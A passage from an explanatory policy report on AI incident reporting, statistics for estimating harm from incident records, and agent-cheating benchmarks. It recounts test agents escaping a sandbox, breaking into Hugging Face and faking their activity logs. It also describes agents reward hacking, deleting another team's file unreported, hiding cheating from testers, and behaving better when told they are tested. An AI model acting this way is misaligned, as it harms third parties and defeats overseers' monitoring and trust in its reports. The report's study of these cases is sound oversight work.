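| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new state office | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

An employer or software company whose hiring tool discriminates does not have to report it under either state law, because both laws concern frontier models and catastrophic or physical harm. In Europe, the reporting duty probably won't apply to such a company for another year.

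### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. AI agents left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, drawing on a later investigation by METR, reported that 700 agents joined the attack.

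Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems within hours. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had shut it down, and then said so publicly. Hugging Face is a technology company that had the skill to detect the attack and was willing to publicise it. A small business might have lacked both the skill and the willingness, and the public might never have heard of the breach.

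California's law did not require a report of the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". The first three categories clearly don't fit, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The fourth category is harder to rule out. METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of safety evaluation, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state could still judge that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

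OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research group GovAI. It isn't obvious that the EU's definition covered the breach either, unless breaking into a company's servers counts as serious harm to property. The regulator at least learned from the notice what had happened. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require the developer to share the lessons with other companies that might be running similar tests.

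The most detailed public account exists because OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but the company restricted what they could examine. Their inquiry covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. Investigators without legal powers must accept such terms to get access. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said that it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

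Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident involving a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Using these disclosures to compare developers' safety requires care, because a company with no known escapes may be safer than OpenAI or may just disclose less.

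State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change, and the Office of Emergency Services said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Leaving out routine incidents is reasonable, but agents escaping a developer's control and attacking another company is not routine. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

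### How a written record becomes evidence

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would build and share their own collections. After eight years, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor blames liability law for much of the companies' reluctance.

The argument is that incident records can help people sue the company that keeps them. Someone suing for damages has to prove harm, and an incident record describes harm. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If an engineer writes that a chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking medication, that the team knew why, and that it had seen the same thing before, the note is useful to the next engineer. It is also very useful to the user's lawyer, because it shows both the cause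 and the company's knowledge. A company therefore has more reason not to write down its failures the better it understands them.

McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Plaintiffs have also brought product liability cases against OpenAI, and Character.AI settled one over a teenager's suicide. Courts seem increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective.

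This evidence shows that companies have a motive to leave failures unrecorded, but not how often they do so, because nobody can count the records that companies chose not to write. Companies also have reasons to document failures. A team that can't remember its last outage will probably repeat it, and a company without records may look careless to a jury. McGregor acknowledges that many firms collect "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". An auditor with inside access should therefore ask for the bug tracker and the complaints inbox, because a company that has no incident log may still have most of the information that would go into one.

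McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For example, the lawyers might tell engineers to make the chatbot refuse to give advice on stopping medication, but not tell them about the user who stopped. This could prevent a repeat and would be better than keeping no record. But it makes products safer partly by making companies less accountable, a drawback McGregor doesn't dwell on. Outsiders would see the requirement but not the reason for it, and an injured person might find it harder to prove what the company knew.

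Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and outsiders know little about how the companies use it.

### Starting with security incidents

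Governments already collect safety data on aircraft, medicines and consumer goods. McGregor thinks that for AI they should start with security incidents, such as break-ins and stolen models. Security specialists have spent decades building ways to report software vulnerabilities, and companies broadly accept that sharing this information helps everyone. But powerful companies will resist if a government collects records of harm, because those records can be used in lawsuits against them. The American agency that collects data on dangerous consumer products still faces challenges to its authority to do so.

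The government could broaden its collection once it had the staff and experience. McGregor also wants the government to label the data clearly as security data. Otherwise, people may assume the collection covers everything that goes wrong with AI, and judge the technology by records that leave out discrimination and self-harm.

This advice is politically realistic, and a security register would have suited the Hugging Face breach well. It would not help someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. The second stage may also never come, because the companies that tolerated the security register would have as much reason as before to oppose a register of harms.

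A bill now before Congress follows much the same plan. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, H.R. 9333 (U.S. Congress, 2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, to run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and to set up a national database of them. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the bill on June 18, 2026.

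The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a safety or security policy. A flaw counts whether or not it has caused harm and whether or not anyone intended it. A company can therefore report a flaw without admitting that it hurt anybody, which avoids McGregor's problem.

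The bill's provisions on incidents are much more cautious. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and campaigners to agree on definitions that separate security incidents from safety incidents, and to assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress, so even if the bill became law now, the United States could still be undecided at the end of 2029 about whether to track AI incidents.

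The bill will probably not become law this year. The House Science Committee sent it to the full House with no votes against. But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor. The next day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House had gone home until after the November elections. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

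Two other House bills would go further by making reporting mandatory. U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, dates from June 25. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, and this appears to be H.R. 9477. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came a month later. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for incident reporting and audits to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

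### Confidential reporting in aviation

Advocates of more reporting by AI companies often cite aviation as a model. Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses and mistakes in confidence. NASA removes the names before adding a report to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

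Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates causes and doesn't punish anyone. Federal law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. The system therefore gives people good reasons to tell the truth about small mistakes and disasters. McGregor calls this a "blameless safety culture" and wants the same for AI.

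A pilot mainly fears a penalty from the FAA, so the FAA can remove the fear by promising not to impose one. An AI company's greatest fear may instead be a lawsuit by someone its product has hurt. A regulator can't waive that person's right to sue, so a legislature would have to change the law.

Removing names from incident reports would do little to hide the company. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone reading an anonymous report about agents escaping a test and attacking a model-hosting site would know whose agents they were. Confidentiality would work better for individual engineers. An engineer who noticed that a monitoring system had missed something could report it to a neutral body, much as a pilot does. SB 53 already protects employees who report certain risks, but legislators removed contractors from that protection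 before the bill passed.

Aviation reports are also more alike than AI incident reports. A near-collision between planes in Denver has a lot in common with one in Dallas. McGregor contrasts two AI incidents: a traffic camera that reads the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. Both belong in an incident database, but they have different causes, and the people who could fix one would know little about the other.

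The agents at OpenAI tampered with the logs, which pilots can't do with a flight recorder. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. An AI equivalent of the flight recorder would have to store its records where the agents couldn't reach them.

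Aviation can still serve as a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and, among other things, distinguishes systems run by a regulator from those run by another agency. NASA's independence from the FAA is probably the easiest part of the aviation model to copy. A state could let developers report near misses to a university or a standards body, while compulsory reports would go to the regulator.

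### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, responds directly to the Hugging Face breach and similar cases. It argues that governments should:

1. make companies report near misses as well as harm
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent
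5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry

The second proposal is the easiest to defend. OpenAI's agents did real damage to another company during an internal test, so where a model was running is a poor guide to how serious an incident was. Developers also tend to have stronger models internally than the ones they have released, and those models may be the first to fail in new ways.

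Compulsory reporting is harder to get right for near misses because there can be so many of them. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week in testing, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tries something forbidden and a filter blocks it. Reporting every attempt would mean 100 reports a week, nearly all of them trivial, and officials could easily overlook a serious one. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside companies, where staff must sort through large numbers of automated alerts.

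A narrower reporting trigger would produce few reports, most of them worth reading. The AI Incident Database usually counts a near harm only when something outside the system prevented it. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to report an agent that got past every safeguard and was stopped only by another company's security team, but not a filter that worked as intended.

Developers can only report the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a law's reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has little reason to look harder for incidents. Regulators could partly fix this by also accepting reports from users and victims, who may notice an incident first. In July, for example, Hugging Face knew about the breach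 before OpenAI did.

Tracing agents and preserving data would both have made that case easier to investigate. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a victim might find out whose they were within minutes, though an agent that can fake a log might also fake an identifier. Sidhu and colleagues think investigators need both technical records, such as what users asked, what agents did and which permissions changed, and organisational records, such as who approved a test and which safeguards it was supposed to have. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine the organisational records at OpenAI.

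The main objection to keeping more data is privacy. Conversation logs can contain medical details, passwords and other information that people never meant to have stored, and removing names doesn't reliably protect those people. A law could reduce the risk by requiring companies to delete logs after a short period by default, but to stop deleting them once an incident occurs. However, if a company discovers the incident months later, it may already have deleted the logs.

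Independent investigations would be expensive, and few people can do them. GovAI would require them only for sufficiently serious cases, which seems sensible, but someone would have to decide which cases qualify. If the developer decided, it could avoid scrutiny by describing an escape as a minor testing error.

Safe harbours raise the opposite worry, that they are too lenient. GovAI's would protect a company that reports its own failure, whereas those for outside auditors protect the people who examine a company. People who have suffered harm could reasonably ask why a company should face a lighter penalty for confessing than for getting caught, particularly if it had ignored earlier warnings.

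*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Read narrowly, this would prevent the report from being used as evidence against the company, but victims could still sue over the harm and prove it from logs, emails and witnesses. This resembles the rule for aviation accident reports, and it would remove much of the danger that McGregor describes. A broader immunity that cancelled the victims' claims would leave them uncompensated, while the lessons from the report would mainly benefit the industry. Either version should exclude companies that destroy evidence or report only after a journalist contacts them about the incident.

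The same proposal includes a deposit, which relies less on leniency. Developers would pay it before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a company with billions in revenue, and someone would still have to judge whether the company had acted in good faith.

Article 73 of the European law already requires providers of high-risk systems to assess and correct the fault. In its last proposal, GovAI also wants someone to check that developers have made the repairs, and wants other developers to hear about them. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full description of how agents escaped could help future attackers. A short warning that a certain kind of test environment had failed would often be enough for other companies to check their own.

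In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see California's law as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. They agree that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law failed to capture the year's best-known AI incident, which is a good reason to widen it if it is supposed to produce evidence.

Broader reporting duties for frontier developers would still miss many incidents, because people can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't observe them. Matias and Zhang point out that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that a threshold based on the computing power used in training doesn't separate harmless agents from those with access to a company's bank account. They suggest judging risk by how independently a system acts, where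 it runs and which tools it can use. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents, which see far more of the failures. Most of these businesses have no safety team and have never heard of an incident report, so Matias and Zhang also call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

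## Estimating which systems can do most harm from incident data

Until companies have to report more, anyone comparing the harm that AI systems do must work from records that miss an unknown share of the incidents. The number of reports about a system depends on how safe it is, but also on how much people use it and how often its failures become public:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

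A chatbot can collect many incident reports because it is dangerous, because it is popular or because journalists follow it closely. The expected number of reports is the incident rate per use multiplied by the amount of use and the probability that an incident is reported. To calculate expected harm, analysts replace the reporting probability with the mean severity of incidents. They have to look outside the incident databases for both the amount of use and the reporting probability.

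### From a count of reports to a ranking

Suppose a general chatbot, A, has 40 reported incidents in a year and a medical chatbot, B, has 5. People used A for 400 million sessions and B for 1 million. About 10% of A's incidents are reported, compared with 50% of B's, because hospitals watch B closely. B's incidents average 20 points on a severity scale, while A's average 2.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
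| Reports | 40 | 5 |
| Estimated incidents (reports ÷ reporting probability) | 400 | 10 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 1 | 10 |
| Total harm, in points | 800 | 200 |
| Harm per million sessions, in points | 2 | 200 |

System A has eight times as many reports as System B and forty times as many incidents, but B's incident rate is ten times as high as A's. When severity is included, A does four times as much total harm as B, but B does a hundred times as much harm per session as A.

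A regulator that can investigate only one system and wants to start where most harm occurs should choose A. Someone deciding whether B may expand should look at harm per session. If B grew to 400 million sessions and its rate stayed the same, it would cause 4,000 incidents and 80,000 points of harm a year. The raw count of reports is useful for few decisions, though a journalist looking for documented cases to follow up would reasonably start with A.

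A hospital choosing between the two systems would also want to know the harm per session, but that rate is useful only if the sessions are comparable. If people mostly ask A about recipes and homework, A could be just as dangerous as B on medical questions and still have a low overall rate. The hospital needs A's rate on medical sessions, which A's developer may be the only one able to calculate.

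These estimates depend heavily on the reporting probabilities. If only 1% of A's incidents become public, A has had 4,000 incidents and its rate is the same as B's. Chance adds more uncertainty, mainly for B. A system that averages between 1.6 and 11.7 reports a year could plausibly produce five in one year, so B's true rate might be anywhere from 3 to 23 incidents per million sessions.

Severe incidents are also more likely to make the news, which raises the average severity in the record. Suppose a system has 990 minor incidents scored at 1 point each and 10 severe ones scored at 50. If journalists cover 1% of the minor incidents and 80% of the severe ones, the record will contain about 10 minor incidents and 8 severe ones, with an average severity of 23 points. The true average is 1.5. An analyst who estimated the total number of incidents correctly and multiplied it by 23 would overstate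 the harm by a factor of about 15. Estimating the number of incidents separately for each level of severity avoids this error.

Comparing two lists of incidents is one way to estimate how many are missing from both. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the second list includes 40% of the incidents on the first. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is 200. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but most AI incident databases draw on the same news coverage. An incident missing from one is probably missing from the others too, so the estimate will be too low. Records that companies must keep by law are a better check, and California requires them for self-driving cars.

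### Borrowing from public health

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the Californian records to test how much news-based data can reveal about risk. Like AI incident reports, the case counts that health officials must act on are late and incomplete, so the paper adapted public health methods to the AI Incident Database and proposed three corrections.

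The correction for delay estimates how many recent incidents have not yet been reported. If a month has 4 reported incidents so far, and 40% of incidents are normally reported that quickly, the corrected count is 10. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The fitted delay distribution has a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports raise the average.

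The correction for exposure divides the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven. The correction for media attention uses the volume of Google searches on a topic to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from extra publicity. This second correction can remove too much. For example, a real wave of deepfake fraud would make more people search for "deepfake", and part of the wave could then be counted as publicity.

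Abraham and colleagues sort each type of incident into one of six phases, much as governments did with COVID-19, rather than trying to calculate an exact risk from the corrected figures. "Endemic" here means continuing at a fairly steady level.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
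| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate that safeguards have not reduced |
| Endemic and mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, mostly mild, with working safeguards |

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to help officials decide where to send people. Rare types might need only occasional monitoring, while types that are expanding rapidly, or are endemic and unmitigated, would justify an investigation. The team's rules assign each month a phase based on how far that month's figure is from the average and whether the figures have been rising over three months.

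### News reports against California's compulsory records

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collision reports with the AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

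The phases matched poorly as well. Over 85 months, the two sources gave the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The news-based phases therefore said almost nothing about the compulsory ones.

Part of this result follows from how the phases are defined. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which automatically placed those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the sources could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance. This agreement is a little better than the overall figure but still too weak to base policy on.

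The sources also cover different events. The database includes incidents from several jurisdictions, and one incident is a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which would not appear in any collision record. A database limited to Californian collisions might have matched better.

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is harder to dismiss. It suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the compulsory records, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same period, the news-based measure of risk rose because coverage had surged. An official relying only on the news would have thought the problem was growing when Cruise had just stopped operating its cars.

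From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives a rough rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, not worse driving, explains the incident counts. They may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have changed.

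The figure of 1.67 cannot fairly be compared with the rate for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. It is inflated because the 39 incidents include software faults that police would not record and some incidents from outside California, while the mileage covers only California. But the database also misses many minor collisions, which lowers the figure.

Severity scores made this analysis worse. The researchers gave negligible incidents a weight of 1, minor ones 3, substantial ones 10 and severe ones 50. The 75 incidents came to 180 points, and none was rated severe, although they included two well-known deaths, one in a Tesla in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018. The scores came from a data field on national security impact, which the researchers acknowledge is a poor measure of physical injury. Moving those two deaths into the severe category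 would increase the total by more than half.

### Deepfakes and the choice of denominator

Self-driving cars are unusual in having official mileage figures. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes or how often, so Abraham and colleagues substituted a count of GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that users can add with one click, for eight popular deepfake programs. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

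The researchers had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used a statistical model to predict the monthly number of incidents from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend, and treated any excess over the prediction as a sign of higher risk. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted signal jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers concluded that deepfakes had gone from dormant to endemic without an outbreak in between.

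The conclusion held under several checks, including shorter half-lives of 6 and 12 months. These checks varied how quickly a star's weight decays, but did not test whether stars are a sensible measure of use. A programmer might star a face-swapping tool and never run it, while a criminal gang might make thousands of videos with one copy. Commercial voice-cloning services may have no public code to star.

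The last eight months of data show how much the risk estimate depends on this choice. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest rate ever, but the adjusted risk was close to the historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Either deepfakes had become less risky per use or stars had grown faster than real use, and the researchers say they can't tell which.

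Calling the later period stable is also questionable, because the model's prediction already includes a trend that curves upward over time. A flat signal means that incidents rose in line with that prediction, so the problem may still be growing.

Even the choice of phase was uncertain. The later period was "endemic and mitigated" under the six-phase rules but "endemic unmitigated" under a simpler three-phase version. The team preferred the second label because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the risk at a structural level. That judgement is reasonable, but the two labels would suggest opposite conclusions to a regulator deciding whether to act.

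The self-driving results are similarly sensitive. Raising one cut-off to half a standard deviation above the average moves 26 of the 128 months from "unmitigated" to "mitigated". The series has at most four incidents a month, so a single news story can change a month's label.

### Whether expert panels can fill the gap

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should determine the phase with help from statistical models, which can't do it alone. Experts know things the records leave out, such as which companies have expanded and where. The public will also hear declarations about risk, careful or not. In early 2026 a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline described the post as a study.

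To demonstrate the idea, the researchers stood in for the experts, using only the database and their own knowledge of the industry. They set aside the few incidents outside California and all those involving Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. From the remaining reports they picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

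The second and third of these match the compulsory data fairly well. The nearest breaks that software found in the collision reports came six months and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023. A person reading the reports had noticed Cruise's exit, which the statistical analysis of the news counts missed.

But the exercise is weak evidence that panels work, because the same team had already analysed the collision data and knew the outcome. The team also assumed that the cars were not getting more dangerous, which a risk estimate should test. The researchers accept that they found changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk. If a software update had doubled the crash rate per mile, this method would have led them to attribute the extra crashes to extra driving.

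Experts may also disagree. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, the agreement between two experts on severity had a kappa of only 0.31, and phases require at least as much judgement. For example, excluding Teslas removes the 2016 death that the statistical analysis treated as a major crisis, but another panel could reasonably have kept it.

In a fair test, researchers would give several expert panels the news records for a field where compulsory data exist, but withhold those data. Each panel would assign phases independently, and the researchers would measure how well the panels agreed with one another and with the withheld data. Some panels should work without the incident database. If they did as well as the others, the accuracy would come mainly from the experts' own knowledge, with the database adding little.

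Panels have one clear advantage in that they can say who is able to respond. Uber suspended testing within nine days of the 2018 death. No company can recall deepfake software, because anonymous users around the world have copied it thousands of times. A regulator might sensibly prioritize a smaller harm that it can reduce.

### CORTEX and the scoring of vulnerabilities

Another approach is to score kinds of failure. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help engineers judge, for example, whether a chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous than a recommendation system that becomes less accurate over time. It sorts the failures in more than 1,200 incidents, drawn largely from the AI Incident Database, into 29 groups of technical vulnerability.

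Each vulnerability goes through five tiers of scoring:

1. The likelihood of the failure is multiplied by its impact, and an exponential function adjusts the result to reflect aversion to risk.
2. Adjustments for context and governance take account of rules such as the EU AI Act.
3. A technical score covers things like exposure to attack and how easily engineers can trace a fault.
4. Further adjustments cover the setting where the system operates and the risk that remains after safeguards.
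5. A simulation varies the inputs many times to show how much the final score could change.

The likelihood in the first tier is the hardest part to estimate from incident records. Suppose a database has 100 reports of chatbots inventing facts and 10 of medical software misreading scans. If people use chatbots 10,000 times as often as the medical software, and the same share of each failure becomes public, the medical failure is 1,000 times as likely per use. A hospital that scored likelihood by the number of reports would wrongly rank the chatbot failure as more likely.

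The simulation can show that a score might plausibly be 6 or 8 instead of 7, given the uncertainty the analyst entered, but it can't correct a mistaken likelihood. If every run starts from the same mistake, thousands of runs will repeat it and make the result look more precise than it is.

In the second tier, a vulnerability may also score higher because the law regulates a particular use strictly, even if harm is rare. This makes sense for a company deciding where to spend its compliance budget, but it makes the score harder to interpret as expected harm.

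Muhammad and colleagues score vulnerabilities, so their method doesn't directly rank products. Two hiring tools could share a vulnerability but differ greatly in how often it causes a wrongful rejection. An auditor could still use the 29 groups as a checklist and the adjustments to explain why the same fault deserves more attention in a hospital than in a music app. The final number is best read as a structured judgement about priorities, unless someone shows that systems with higher scores later do more harm.

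### Systems that have no record

Incident data measure harm that has already happened and become public. A system's capacity for harm can be very different from its recorded harm, particularly if the system is new, its worst failure is very rare, or only its developer uses it.

A new system may have no recorded incidents because few people have tried it. If there are no incidents in 10,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 300 per million, which is 30 times the rate of the medical chatbot in the earlier example. This limit comes from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3 ÷ *n* when there are no events in *n* trials. If only 10% of incidents would have become public, the limit rises to 3,000 per million.

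The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to detect from an incident record. A system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that injures 10,000 people has an expected harm of ten injuries a year, twice that of a system that injures five people every year. After a decade, there is still a 99% chance that the first system has hurt nobody, while the second has 50 injuries on file.

Records of near misses would help, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the routine near-miss monitoring in other high-risk industries.

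Models that only their developers use may never appear in a public incident database, however much harm they could do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal OpenAI test.

Researchers can measure a model's capacity for harm directly by setting it a dangerous task under controlled conditions. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models found a way to break into it. The institute learned this without anyone suffering an attack, and more clearly than it could have from any number of incident reports.

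The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what happens in public use. For deliberate misuse, expected harm depends on how many people try, how often the safeguards fail, how often the attack then works and how bad the consequences are. The Zero Energy test provides evidence about whether an attack works. An analyst who ranked systems by that alone would rate a well-guarded model as more dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can misuse.

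### Tests with a known denominator

Standardised tests avoid two of the main problems with incident data. The researcher decides how many times each model attempts a task, so the exposure is known and equal. The researcher can also inspect every attempt, so finding failures doesn't depend on journalists reporting them.

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 such benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

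Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
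| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2% to 7.8%, and narrowing it would take more runs.

These are incident rates, so estimating total harm also requires data on exposure and severity. If the test rates held in ordinary use, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 800,000 times in 100 million tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat 628,000 times in 1 million. Astra would have more incidents despite its much lower rate because people used it more. The score also counts every kind of cheating equally, whether the agent destroys a colleague's work or takes a shortcut that hurts nobody.

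The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents process email from strangers may care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

Rates measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use, because some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one sentence to a task to tell the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments on one kind of task, and peralice calls them very tentative. But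 if the effect is general, a benchmark could understate one model's rate fivefold and leave another's almost unchanged, which would distort the ranking of models as well as their measured rates.

The choice of tasks also affects how models compare. On a different benchmark that peralice helped run, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, but the two models are tied in Gray Swan's results. Both results could be right, since each is an average over a chosen set of scenarios, and real users bring a different mix of tasks.

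Testers can also miss cheating that happens in front of them. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that all five models it examined had cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts to cheat in 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either, so the institute's staff check the runs by hand before publishing results. The last term in the identity for expected reports becomes the chance that the tester catches the failure, which is much higher than the chance that a journalist would, but below 100%.

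Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

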